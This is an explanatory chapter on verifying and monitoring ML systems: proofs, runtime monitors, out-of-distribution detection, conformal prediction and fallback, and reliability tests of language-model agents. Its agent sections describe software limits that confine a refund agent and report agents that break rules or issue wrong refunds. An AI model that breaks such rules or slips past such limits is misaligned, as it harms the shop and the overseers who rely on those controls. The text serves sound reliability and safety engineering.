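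AI can already do much of the work of building verifiers. Two researchers had Claude Code, an AI programming tool, write a verifier called Vibecheck over two months. Vibecheck came second in the 2026 competition and solved 3,108 of the 3,373 problems in the main track without a penalty. This is evidence from testing, so a hidden error in Vibecheck could still produce a false proof, as it could in a verifier written by people.

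A *machine-checked proof* avoids this problem. The tool that finds the proof also writes out every step, and a small, trusted program called a kernel checks the steps. It then doesn't matter whether a person or an AI found the proof, or how reliable the author is. Checking a proof takes little effort, even though finding it may take an enormous amount. The competition doesn't yet require such proofs, although the organisers name this as a long-term goal.

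With a reliable kernel, AI could make proofs faster and cheaper and extend them to systems that were too laborious to verify before. But it cannot prove a false statement, and more than a third of the problems that the winner solved in 2026 had counterexamples. The kernel also does not check whether $S$ matches the conditions of use or whether $P$ expresses what people want. Ammann expects trust to rest mainly on the specifications and assumptions, which people will have to examine carefully, and notes that users also need good reason to believe that a proof applies to the system they are using. For the taxiing aircraft, an AI could prove within moments that the controller copes with a push of 0.4 metres per step, but someone would still have to measure the wind at the airport to check that this figure is realistic.

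*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) argues that some limits on verification would remain however good provers became. It treats an AI system's behaviour as a string of symbols and compliance with a policy as a property of that string, then uses the amount of information in the string to derive limits on what a verifier can prove. Such results rule out a verifier that settles every case, but still allow proofs about a particular ReLU network on a bounded set of inputs. For those problems, a complete method will always finish in principle, though perhaps not within any useful time.

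## Runtime monitoring and fallback

A proof that an aircraft stays near the centre line holds only while the wind is no stronger than the engineers assumed. A *runtime monitor* checks such assumptions during use. If a wind sensor reports gusts above the limit, the monitor raises an alarm and triggers a *fallback*, such as stopping the aircraft or handing it over to the pilot.

Every monitor compares a signal with a threshold. In a car with a pedestrian detector, the signal can describe the conditions outside, how unfamiliar the image is, how uncertain the detector is, or how safe the car's next action would be. The settings below are invented:

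| What the monitor checks | Signal | Threshold | Alarm | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating conditions | Visibility, from a separate sensor | 100 m | Visibility below 100 m for one second | Slow down, then stop or hand over |
| Unfamiliar input | Distance between the image and the training images | The distance that 1% of ordinary images exceed | 5 of the last 10 images exceed it | Slow down and rely on radar |
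| Model's uncertainty | Probability the detector assigns to its answer | 90% | Three images in a row below 90% | Act as if a pedestrian were there |
| Safety of the output | Clear road ahead, minus the stopping distance at the planned speed | 5 m | Less than 5 m left over | A simple controller brakes |

A detector can miss a pedestrian on a clear day, on a familiar street and with high confidence. In that case, only the last monitor could prevent a collision, and only if another sensor has detected an obstacle.

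### Checking the conditions

A condition monitor compares measurements with the limits in the ODD. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025), in *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, design one for a self-parking car. They trace each hazard back to measurable conditions and divide each condition into ranges. Fog, for example, has five classes, from visibility above 1,610 metres to below 60 metres. A Bayesian network, a diagram of causes and effects with probabilities attached, combines the live readings with evidence about the training data, the model and the tests. It outputs the probability that the object detector is working correctly, so the car can respond when several conditions are mildly bad at once, even if each is within its limit.

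The score that Christensen and colleagues derive from recorded operating states can serve the same purpose. They point out that it falls smoothly as a system moves away from familiar states, so engineers can set a warning level that the score reaches before the system leaves the ODD.

Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance also use an algorithm to refine the limits with simulated drives. In their example, one resulting rule excludes all speeds above 43.79 km/h, while another permits speeds above 56.64 km/h in the same light, fog and sun if there is little rain. The two rules conflict for a car travelling at 60 km/h in light rain, so an engineer has to check such limits before a monitor uses them.

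### Why most alarms are false

Fog appears in 1% of images, and detector A errs in 40% of those, or 0.40% of all images. Suppose a monitor raises an alarm on 95% of the foggy images and the car ignores A whenever it does. Errors in fog then fall to 0.01 × 0.05 × 0.40, or 0.02% of all images.

Suppose that the monitor also raises an alarm on 2% of images without fog. Per million images, this gives:

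| | Images | Alarms | Images without an alarm | A's errors on those |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 10,000 | 9,500 | 500 | 200 |
| No fog | 990,000 | 19,800 | 970,200 | about 13,430 |
| **Total** | 1,000,000 | 29,300 | 970,700 | about 13,630 |

About 68% of the alarms are false (19,800 of 29,300), even though the monitor is right about 98% of fog-free images. With $q$ for the share of fog, $r$ for the share of fog that the monitor recognises and $a$ for its false-alarm rate, the share of false alarms is

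$$\frac{a(1-q)}{a(1-q)+rq}$$

With the same monitor, 16% of alarms are false in a valley with 10% fog, compared with 95% in a city with 0.1% fog.

A false-alarm rate of 2% per image is also far too high for a driver, because at ten images a second it means a false alarm every five seconds on average. Developers can require several images to agree before sounding the alarm, but this helps less if a wet road causes glare for minutes at a time. The rate also depends on the unit counted. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) tests alarms that predict when drivers will take over from driving automation. At one setting, the false-alarm rate is 5.3% per time interval but 10.0% per window, and neither figure gives the number of false alarms per hour of driving.

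### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong answers

A visibility sensor will not detect that a painted building looks like a bus. *Out-of-distribution detection* is meant to flag any input that differs from the training data, whatever the reason. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a traffic-sign reader for European cars. A Chinese sign is outside the reader's operational design domain (ODD). A monitor that checks only the ODD would accept a rare European sign, even though the network may not have learned it from a handful of training images.

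Many detectors of unfamiliar inputs use the monitored network itself. A common score compares the network's internal features $e(x)$, the list of numbers it computes just before its answer, with the average features $\mu_c$ of each class in the training data:

$$s(x)=\min_c\,(e(x)-\mu_c)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(e(x)-\mu_c)$$

The matrix $\Sigma$ describes how much features normally vary, so the score is high if an image is unusually far from every class. Another method treats a low probability for the network's top prediction as a sign that the image is unfamiliar.

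Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that neither distance scores nor uncertainty scores measure unfamiliarity. A network learns only the features that separate its own classes. When they trained one on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs, the dogs' features overlapped with the cats'. The distance score ranked a random dog as more unfamiliar than a random familiar image 54% of the time, barely better than chance. Uncertainty scores can be high even for familiar images, because a network may be unsure which of two objects in a photograph to name even if such photographs were common in training. Across 14 image networks, uncertainty thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar images also accepted more than 60% of unfamiliar ones on average.

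Larger models and more training data reduce these errors only slowly. Li and colleagues also tested a popular remedy, training the network to be unsure about a set of unfamiliar images. This usually improved the detection of new classes, but it reduced accuracy on altered images of familiar classes by more than 10%. A developer who wants the detector to work in fog should therefore be wary of this training.

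Even perfect detection of unfamiliar inputs would not catch every error. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022), Guérin, Delmas and colleagues simulated a perfect detector by using the known origin of each image. They tested it on 27 sets of unfamiliar images, with two networks per set. In most tests, the detector missed more than 7% of the network's errors, because the network also makes mistakes on familiar images. It also rejected many correct answers. When they brightened test photographs in three steps, one network's accuracy fell from 94% to 80%, then 55%, then 38%. At the first step, a monitor that rejects every brightened image would discard four correct answers for each wrong one.

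Guérin and colleagues conclude that developers should judge monitors by the errors they catch. This is the right measure if alarms are meant to block wrong answers. An alarm about unfamiliar inputs can still be useful when the current answer is correct, because it warns that earlier test results may no longer apply.

### Three monitors on a landing aircraft

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) tested three monitors together on a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. The first checks whether the aircraft's position and attitude are within the operational design domain (ODD). The second measures each image's brightness, saturation, edges and entropy (roughly, how varied its pixels are), and rejects images with extreme values. The third compares the network's internal values with those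 recorded when its output was correct.

The network erred on 20.2% of 2,212 simulated images, by a strict standard that requires the predicted and true outlines to overlap by at least 70%. Dario and colleagues report results as shares of all images. Converted to shares of the network's wrong and right answers, they are:

| Monitor | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | Error rate on accepted images |
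|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 20.2% |
| Conditions | 23% | 20% | 19.6% |
| Unfamiliar images | 20% | 19% | 19.9% |
| Internal values | 20% | 8% | 18.1% |
| All three | 48% | 39% | 17.7% |

Together, the monitors rejected nearly half of the errors, but they also rejected 41% of all images. Rejecting images at random at that rate would have removed about 41% of the errors. Only the monitor of internal values was clearly better than chance at finding errors, and the monitor of unfamiliar images was hardly better than chance. Dario and colleagues chose simple monitors to illustrate the categories, and they conclude that the monitors still reject too many correct answers for safety-critical use.

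They then corrupted the images in ways they had not used to set the thresholds. The monitor of conditions could not notice these changes, because its data contained no information about the weather. The other two gave very different results:

| Corruption | Network's error rate | Unfamiliar-image monitor rejects: wrong / right answers | Internal-value monitor rejects: wrong / right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
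| Light fog | 24% | 37% / 41% | 21% / 10% |
| Dense fog | 29% | 96% / 94% | 27% / 13% |
| Medium frosted blur | 39% | 16% / 22% | 16% / 18% |
| Strong noise | 82% | 100% / 100% | 6% / 46% |

The unfamiliar-image monitor rejected about 95% of images with dense fog, as in the example with detector A. But it also rejected 19% of uncorrupted images, so if 1% of images in use had dense fog and the rest were uncorrupted, about 95% of its alarms would be false. In light fog and frosted blur, it rejected a larger share of correct answers than of incorrect ones.

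In strong noise, the internal-value monitor rejected nearly half of the right answers and almost none of the wrong ones, probably because it checks only the objects the network reports. If the network misses the runway, the monitor has nothing to check, and the same would be true if it missed a pedestrian.

*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) proposes checking the network's internal values more directly and discarding a prediction if the features needed for the task are absent, even if the image looks normal and the network's confidence is high. EASA's guidance lists this internal representation of the situation as something to monitor, alongside inputs and outputs.

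### Thresholds for unexpected shifts

A monitor that can separate right answers from wrong ones may still perform badly because its threshold is badly set. Dang, Delmas and colleagues (2024), in *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?*, tested this with 24 monitors and nine kinds of shift, including new classes, blur and deliberate attacks. They set each threshold in four ways: with ordinary images alone, with examples of the shift the monitor would later face, with examples of the other eight shifts, or with examples of all nine.

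Thresholds worked best when set with examples of the shift the monitor would face. Adding the other eight shifts made the results worse, because their scores ranged so widely that the threshold no longer suited that shift. For a developer who doesn't know which shift to expect, setting the threshold with ordinary images alone worked at least as well as using a mixture of other shifts. This limits what published detection rates can show, since many developers tune and test their monitors on the same kinds of shift. Dang and colleagues note that a developer who already had examples of a shift would normally use them to train the network itself.

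The best type of detector also depends on the use. *SABRE* (2026) reports that several detectors that excel on everyday photographs perform worse than chance on images of human tissue, where they rank ordinary tissue as stranger than real outliers. In *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* (2026), replacing only the vision-language model changed which detector was best in 7 of 13 tests. *Tippett-minimum Fusion of Representation-space Diffusion Models for Multi-Encoder Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) found that DINOv2, an image model, gives the best signal for detecting new classes but barely responds to blur and noise, which its developers designed it to ignore. If a network's features stay the same in fog, they help it recognise pedestrians, but a monitor that relies on those features cannot detect the fog.

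Systems that act are harder to monitor because their actions affect what they observe next. In *OOD-RL-Bench*, Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) tested eight detectors on an agent that lands a simulated spacecraft. Several reliably detected corrupted observations and sudden changes of regime. Delayed observations and changes in the effects of the agent's actions were hard to detect, perhaps because each observation can look normal on its own.

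### What conformal prediction guarantees

*Conformal prediction* chooses a threshold with a statistical guarantee. It replaces a single answer with a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability, such as 95%. If the pedestrian detector's set includes both "pedestrian" and "no pedestrian", the prediction is uncertain, and the car can slow down.

The usual version works as follows:

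1. Take $n$ images with known answers that the developers did not use for training.
2. Give each image a score for how badly the right answer fits, such as 1 minus the probability that the network assigns to it.
3. Sort the scores and use the one in position $\lceil(n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$ as the threshold, where $\alpha$ is the permitted share of misses.
4. For a new image, include every answer whose score is at or below the threshold.

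With 999 images and $\alpha$ at 5%, the threshold is the 950th smallest score. The guarantee is

$$\Pr\big(Y\in C(X)\big)\ge 1-\alpha$$

where $C(X)$ is the set for the new image $X$ and $Y$ is its right answer. It requires *exchangeability*, which means that the old images and the new one are equally likely to have arrived in any order. The new image's score is then equally likely to take any of the 1,000 positions in the combined ranking, so it is among the lowest 950 with a probability of 95%. The network can be as inaccurate as it likes, although a poor one will often produce sets with both answers.

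This guarantee is an average over all images. If the sets contain the right answer for 96% of images without fog and for none of the foggy images, the average is 0.99 × 96% + 0.01 × 0% = 95.04%, and the guarantee holds. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (2026) warns that good average coverage can hide systematic failure where reliability matters most. If the car then moves to the valley with 10% fog, average coverage falls to 86.4%. The guarantee doesn't apply there because the new images are not exchangeable with the old ones.

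Engineers can extend the guarantee to each kind of weather by calibrating a separate threshold for each one. For fog, they need enough foggy images with known answers, and the car has to recognise fog to choose the right threshold. According to *Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* (2025), the standard version also requires groups that don't overlap, though newer methods relax this. *Conditional Conformal Risk Adaptation* (2025) cites proofs that, without assumptions about the distribution, engineers cannot keep dividing the groups until every possible image has its own guarantee.

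Robot developers set alarm thresholds by recording a failure score during successful runs and choosing a threshold that a new successful run should have at most a 5% chance of exceeding. This limits false alarms without requiring examples of failure, but it does not guarantee that the alarm will detect any failures.

*Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026) uses 19 successful runs per task, the fewest that allow a 5% limit on the false-alarm rate, so the alarm threshold is the highest score in any of them. The limit applies to the average rate over all the sets of 19 runs that the developers might have recorded. If runs are independent, a particular set has a 38% chance of giving a false-alarm rate above 5% and a 14% chance of giving one above 10%. With only eight examples, the lowest possible limit is one in nine. *How Many Categories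 Are Enough?* (2026) explains that a monitor with a stricter limit then never raises an alarm, so it detects no failures.

Deployment often breaks exchangeability. Successive moments in a robot's run resemble each other, sensors drift, and parts wear out, as *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) acknowledges. Counting each run as one example addresses the resemblance but not the drift or wear. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) applies thresholds from familiar tasks to new ones and describes exchangeability as approximate in that setting, though its scores for successful runs stayed similar. In *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026), thresholds set on training data gave nearly twice the intended false-alarm rate on test data.

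### Alarms that come too late

A correct alarm is useful only if there is still time to act. *Adaptive Multi-Mode Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) evaluates a monitor for self-driving cars by its worst-case average delay in detecting a change and by the mean time between false alarms when nothing has changed. Reducing the delay usually makes false alarms more frequent.

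The *cumulative sum*, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, shows why. It adds up evidence over time:

$$g_t=\max(0,\;g_{t-1}+e_t-v-k)$$

Here $e_t$ is the current score, $v$ is its normal average and $k$ is a small allowance for random variation. Suppose $v$ is 0, $k$ is 0.5 and fog raises the average score to 1.5. The sum then grows by about 1 per image. With a threshold of 10 and ten images a second, the alarm sounds after about one second. A threshold of 30 gives far fewer false alarms, but the alarm then takes about three seconds, during which a car at 80 km/h travels 67 metres.

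*Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) notes that a short average delay can be misleading, because a detector can achieve one by raising an alarm immediately on every run or by catching only a few failures. The paper therefore combines detection, false alarms and time in one score.

Handing over to a person requires a particularly early warning. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* reports that its model predicted 33% of 308 takeovers, but only 20% at least one second ahead, with false alarms in 2.3% of windows. In *BATON* (2026), a benchmark of handovers in both directions between drivers and automation, the best models for three prediction tasks predicted between 2% and 28% of the handovers at one false alarm per hour. These models predict what drivers and automation will do, not whether a detector will fail,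 but the results suggest that a carmaker cannot yet count on a monitor to warn drivers early without too many false alarms.

### Switching while a safe action remains

When no person can take over, the system needs an automatic fallback. In the *Simplex* design, a high-performance controller, which may be a neural network, runs the system most of the time. A simpler safe controller stands by, and a monitor switches control between the two. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) explains that engineers originally used Simplex to try out new controllers on safety-critical systems and to update controllers while they were running. The neural network needs no guarantee of its own because the safety argument depends on the safe controller and the monitor, which are small enough to verify with the formal methods described earlier.

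The monitor must switch to the safe controller while that controller can still prevent harm. Let $R$ be the set of states from which the safe controller can keep the system safe. Before each step, the monitor checks whether every state that the network's proposed action could lead to before the next check is in $R$. If so, the action goes ahead. Otherwise, the safe controller takes over while the system is still in $R$. A system that starts in $R$ therefore stays safe whatever the network proposes.

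For a car in thickening fog, a safe state is one in which it can stop within the distance it can see. At speed $v$, with a delay $t$ before braking and a deceleration $b$, it needs

$$d=vt+\frac{v^2}{2b}$$

At 80 km/h, a car with a one-second delay and a deceleration of 6 m/s² needs about 63 metres to stop. If the monitor raises the alarm only when visibility has dropped to 60 metres, the car cannot stop in time for an obstacle that appears at the edge of its view, even if the alarm is correct and the brakes work. The threshold has to be higher, and higher still if the fog is thickening quickly. At 50 km/h, the same car can stop within 30 metres.

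The size of $R$ also determines how much freedom the network has. If engineers can prove safety only for a small region, the monitor will often interrupt the network unnecessarily. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) address this for a mobile robot in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*. They prepare several safe controllers in advance and, while the robot is running, work out the region in which those controllers can keep it safe in its current situation. Their system remained safe when they injected faults, including when the main controller had learned by imitation.

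The argument assumes that the monitor can determine the system's state. Position sensors can supply this for a controller that holds an aircraft on the centre line. But a monitor for a pedestrian detector would need to establish whether someone is standing in the road, which is the detector's own task. A second copy of the detector would probably miss the same person. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) favours backups with different algorithms or sensors, because duplicates can share a design fault.

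### Adding up the failures

The chance that a monitored system fails is the sum of three parts: failures inside the ODD, failures after an exit from the ODD that the monitor misses, and failed fallbacks. With the symbols from the false-alarm formula,

$$P(\text{failure})=\underbrace{(1-q)(1-a)\,e_{\text{in}}}_{\text{inside the ODD}}+\underbrace{q(1-r)\,e_{\text{out}}}_{\text{undetected exits}}+\underbrace{\big[(1-q)a+qr\big]\,\varphi}_{\text{failed fallbacks}}$$

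Here $e_{\text{in}}$ and $e_{\text{out}}$ are the detector's error rates inside and outside the ODD, and $\varphi$ is the probability that a fallback fails. The formula treats false alarms as unrelated to the detector's errors and counts a failed fallback as one wrong answer.

Suppose that the ODD excludes fog, that detector A has the monitor described above, and that 1% of fallbacks fail:

| | Without a monitor | With the monitor |
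|---|---|---|
| Inside the ODD | 1.37% | 1.343% |
| Undetected exits | 0.40% | 0.020% |
| Failed fallbacks | 0% | 0.029% |
| **Total** | **1.77%** | **1.392%** |

The monitor nearly eliminates errors in fog but introduces failed fallbacks, two-thirds of which follow false alarms. If more than about 14% of fallbacks failed, the car would have more failures with the monitor than without it. The small drop in errors inside the ODD occurs only because false alarms stop the detector from being used on some images. More than 96% of the remaining failures are inside the ODD, where a better fog monitor cannot help. Reducing them requires a better detector or monitors that detect errors in ordinary weather.

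*Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) divides the safety argument for leaving an ODD into reading the conditions correctly, recognising that they are outside the limits, and carrying out the manoeuvre that brings the vehicle to a safe state. The first two steps determine the detection rate $r$, and the manoeuvre's failure rate belongs in $\varphi$. If a sensor reads visibility correctly in 98% of foggy cases and the monitor then recognises the exit in 97% of those, $r$ is about 95%.

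A single value for $\varphi$ can also be misleading. Stopping is usually safe on an empty street in clear weather, but in dense fog another driver may hit the stationary car from behind. If 20% of fallbacks fail in fog and 1% elsewhere, failed fallbacks rise from 0.029% to 0.21% of use. The higher figure is about ten times the share of undetected errors in fog. Engineers therefore need to test the fallback in the kind of fog that triggers it.

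## Language models and agents with open-ended use

A car can measure visibility and compare it with a limit in metres, but a chatbot has no similar measurement for the messages it receives, because customers can write anything and a language model, which generates text in reply to text, will answer nearly all of it. An *agent* is a language model that can also call tools, such as an order database or a payment service, read the results and choose its next step. Its operating conditions depend partly on its own actions, because these affect what it reads later.

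Engineers need a definition of failure, the frequency of each kind of demand and the limits of the operating conditions to calculate a system's reliability as a probability. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that engineers have none of these for agents. An agent can reach the right result by breaking a rule, it can encounter web pages and instructions that nobody listed in advance, and the software and data around it keep changing.

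A company that runs a chatbot can partly solve the frequency problem by drawing random conversations from its logs. Graders must then decide which answers were wrong, and competent graders may disagree about advice on a difficult letter to a landlord, whereas a second look at a photograph usually settles whether it shows a pedestrian. The result also covers only that company's customers in that period. The developer of a general-purpose model has no agreed distribution to test against, since a school and a law firm will use the same model for different things.

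### One assessment for each use

Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, proposed extending the operational design domain (ODD) from cars to AI systems in general. Khlaaf's version has five groups of attributes:

- *Application or domain*, such as finance, law or health.
- *Users and agents*, including the people whom the data describe and the exact role of anyone who checks the output.
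- *Vector*, the part of the system through which harm can arise, such as a sensor, the training data or the user interface.
- *Protected characteristics*, such as age, disability and language.
- *Assets*, such as data, money and computing equipment.

Khlaaf argues that nobody can assess the risks of a general-purpose model without such a domain, because the model has too many applications. Developers should instead assess the risks of each intended use separately. Aviation authorities similarly certify a particular aircraft design and have no procedure for vehicles in general.

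The advice is sound, but the attributes are categories for finding hazards, and software cannot check most of them as limits. For example, a shop might restrict its chatbot to commerce, and a customer returning a medicine might ask whether it is safe to take with alcohol. The message concerns both a return and the customer's health, so someone still has to specify the right response. Khlaaf also does not explain how to estimate the likelihood of each harm.

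### Profiles for agents in finance

Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, a working draft linked to the non-profit MLCommons, propose a standard document for each deployed agent. It covers one exact combination of model, software, tools and permissions, and claims that the agent works reliably within a boundary with four parts:

| Part of the boundary | What the profile records |
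|---|---|
| Autonomy | One of five tiers, from no power to act up to acting without approval at the time |
| Operational design domain | Use case, data, operational scope, customers, jurisdiction and cost of failure |
| Actions | Permitted and prohibited actions, from twelve classes ordered by how hard they are to undo and how much damage they can do |
| Controls | Permission limits, approval steps, logs and other safeguards |

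The draft lists 52 possible use cases, and the list is expected to grow. An agent should recognise when a request falls outside its assessed domain, and then halt, refuse or escalate as its profile specifies. For example, a market research agent should refuse to handle margin calls (demands for extra collateral).

Deciding whether a request falls outside the agent's domain is itself a language task, and models make mistakes at it. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) cites tests in which leading models failed to detect about 12% of plain out-of-domain requests and 71% of those that testers had altered to mislead them. A bank should therefore enforce the domain's limits in software wherever it can, and measure the agent's error rate where only the agent can judge whether a request is within them.

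Autonomy also depends on how carefully people review the agent's actions. If a person must approve every important action, the agent belongs in a middle tier. But if the logs show that the reviewer approves everything by reflex, Hsu and colleagues move the agent to a higher tier, whatever its settings. Banks can test reviewers by adding incorrect proposals and making sure that none takes effect.

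Each profile has minimum conditions, called *floors*. An agent that fails one gets no profile, however good its average performance. A profile lapses after a set period, one month in the draft's examples, or after any material change. The draft gives banks a shared vocabulary but reports no results from real deployments. Its examples require boundary detection "above the mandatory threshold" without giving a number.

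### A refund agent

An online shop could write the following operating conditions for an agent that handles refunds. The $500 limit comes from an example by Rabanser and colleagues, and the other details are invented.

| Condition | Stated limit | Required response outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Use | Orders from this shop, in one country | Pass the request to a person |
| User | A logged-in customer who placed the order | Refuse to open the order |
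| Tools | Look up an order, read the policy, refund the original card, write to the customer, call a person | None needed, because the agent has no other tools |
| Amount | At most $500 per order, and never more than the customer paid | Ask a supervisor, or refuse if the customer paid less |
| Daily total | $20,000 | Stop all refunds until a person has checked |
| Information | Order number and reason both known | Ask the customer |
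| Policy | One version in force | Pass the request to a person |
| Tool faults | Payment service replies within 30 seconds | Check whether the refund went through before trying again |

A small program between the agent and the payment service can enforce the amount. If $a$ is the proposed refund, $b$ the price paid and $r$ the sum of earlier refunds on the order, the program accepts the refund without a supervisor only if

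$$0<a\le\min(500,\,b)-r$$

The program doesn't read the conversation, so the limit holds for every possible message, and the shop needs no input distribution to establish it. The shop does need correct values of $b$ and $r$, and it must ensure that the agent cannot reach the payment service by another route. The program must also handle refunds on the same order one at a time, because two simultaneous requests could otherwise both use the old value of $r$.

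The last row of the table covers payment requests that time out. Such a request may have succeeded, so an agent that repeats it may pay twice. The formula prevents this only if the shop's records already include the first payment.

The agent's main action, moving money, is serious under Hsu and colleagues' classification. They count it as irreversible even in small amounts, and they place an agent that does it without approval at the time in the highest autonomy tier.

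The program cannot determine whether a vase arrived broken. If the agent handles 10,000 requests a year and wrongly approves 5% of them, with an average refund of $60, the shop would lose $30,000 a year even though the agent never breached the limits. The shop has to test the agent's judgement to find that error rate.

### Fifteen models and twelve measures

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two sets of tasks. GAIA has 165 questions that require web browsing, files and several steps of reasoning. τ-bench simulates customer service, with refunds, bookings and cancellations. They used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks, because other researchers had found errors in the remaining 24. Each agent attempted every task five times under the same conditions, as well as under altered ones. Their twelve measures fall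 into four groups:

| Group | Measures |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Same outcome in repeated runs; same mix of actions; same order of actions; similar cost and time |
| Robustness | Accuracy kept under tool faults, under changed formats and under reworded instructions |
| Predictability | Confidence that matches the success rate; higher confidence in successes than in failures; a score that combines both |
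| Safety | Share of tasks without a rule violation; severity of the violations that occur |

For outcome consistency, let $\hat p_t$ be the share of successful runs on task $t$, and $T$ the number of tasks. The score is

$$C=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}(2\hat p_t-1)^2$$

An agent that always solves the same 60% of tasks scores 1 for consistency, and the shop can work around its failures because they are always on the same tasks. An agent that has a 60% chance on every task scores 0.04 over many runs, though with only five runs chance raises this to about 0.23 on average. An agent that always fails is also consistent, so it scores 1 too.

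Rabanser and colleagues altered the operating conditions in three ways. Each robustness measure is the accuracy under altered conditions divided by normal accuracy, capped at 1. Like other scores based on a drop in performance, it can be high for an agent that does badly under both normal and altered conditions.

A program intercepts the agent's tool calls and injects a fault, such as a timeout or a server error, into 20% of them. According to the published pseudocode, the program then retries each failed call up to three times, with success rates of 30%, 50% and 70%. The agent therefore encounters a fault in only 2.1% of its calls (0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3), and about four in five tasks with ten calls would contain no fault visible to the agent. Most models scored close to the maximum, perhaps partly because the test is mild.

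*Environment.* The testers changed data formats but kept the meaning. They renamed a field from "flight_number" to "flightNumber", wrote 14:00 as 2:00 PM, and wrapped each database reply in an extra layer of data. Most models coped well with this too. The testers did not try larger changes, such as a new version of a tool or a reorganised database.

Rabanser and colleagues tested robustness to prompt wording by having GPT-4o, an older model, rewrite each instruction in five ways, with the typing errors, abbreviations and sentence fragments typical of real users. Models differed more on this measure than on any other, especially on GAIA. The researchers suggest that a slight misreading does little damage in a customer-service task, which allows few valid sequences of actions, but can start a completely different search in open web research. If they are right, narrowing a task makes the agent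 more robust and the task easier to specify.

### Reliability as accuracy rose

Accuracy rose steadily on both sets of tasks. Overall reliability, the mean of the consistency, robustness and predictability scores, rose moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Outcome consistency remained low, even though the testers had removed deliberate randomness from the models' output where the settings allowed it. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action in each run but in a different order. Larger models were often less consistent than smaller ones.

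Even the small rise in overall reliability may partly reflect higher accuracy. The predictability score is 1 minus the mean squared gap between the agent's confidence and the result, which counts as 1 for success and 0 for failure. An agent that succeeds half the time and always reports 50% confidence scores 0.75. One that succeeds 90% of the time and always reports 90% scores 0.91, although neither agent can identify which tasks it will fail.

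Rabanser and colleagues argue that developers need to improve more than accuracy, because current agents are far from perfectly accurate and two agents with equal accuracy can fail in very different ways. They accept that a perfectly accurate agent would also be perfectly reliable. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026) reports uneven reliability even on elementary skills tested with single prompts. In an agent, one such error can make a long task fail.

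On τ-bench, the most common rule violation was a wrong charge or refund, so the shop should not rely on the model behind its refund agent to get the amount right. Most models' confidence on τ-bench was also no better than chance at separating successes from failures, so the shop cannot use it to decide which refunds a person should review. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better.

Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of the overall score because an average could hide rare disasters. An agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes catastrophic harm in the remaining 1% would look nearly perfect. They report safety separately and treat any decline as a breach of a hard limit. But their separate safety score is also an average:

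$$\text{safety}=1-(\text{share of tasks with a violation})\times(\text{mean severity})$$

A violation of the highest severity, 1, in 1% of tasks gives a score of 0.99, and so does a minor violation of severity 0.25 in 4% of tasks. A shop that wants to prevent disasters therefore needs a separate limit on severe violations. It would also need its own way to identify them, because GPT-4o judged both the violations and their severity in the study.

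### Wrong information in a familiar format

*AgentPerturb* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models, including GPT-5.6-Sol and Claude Opus 5, which are newer than any in the earlier study. It altered one of four things the agent reads: the user's message, the written procedures, the context from earlier work or the descriptions of the tools. Each alteration removed something, added something irrelevant or made something wrong, which gives twelve combinations. Every altered task still had a solution, and the agent could ask a simulated user for any missing information.

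They used 25 tasks from APEX-Agents, which covers banking, consulting and law, and 25 from Toolathlon, which covers work across several software applications. The table gives scores in per cent for five of the models and the average for all ten:

| Model | APEX-Agents, normal | APEX-Agents, altered | Toolathlon, normal | Toolathlon, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 85.5 | 80.6 | 34.0 | 29.7 |
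| Claude Opus 5 | 81.0 | 68.2 | 32.0 | 28.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84.0 | 80.3 | 32.0 | 24.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 88.0 | 47.0 | 28.0 | 21.4 |
| Kimi-K3 | 40.0 | 39.0 | 32.0 | 23.0 |
| **Average of ten** | **70.3** | **55.0** | **25.0** | **18.4** |

On average, the models lost 21.8% of their normal score on APEX-Agents and 26.4% on Toolathlon. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had the highest normal score on APEX-Agents but lost nearly half of it. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has almost the same general capability on a published index but lost only 4.4%. More capable models tended to lose less, but the link was weak and not statistically significant. The ranking changed between the two sets of tasks, so a buyer cannot infer robustness in one setting from results in another. With 25 tasks, each task is worth four points of the normal score, so small differences between models mean little.

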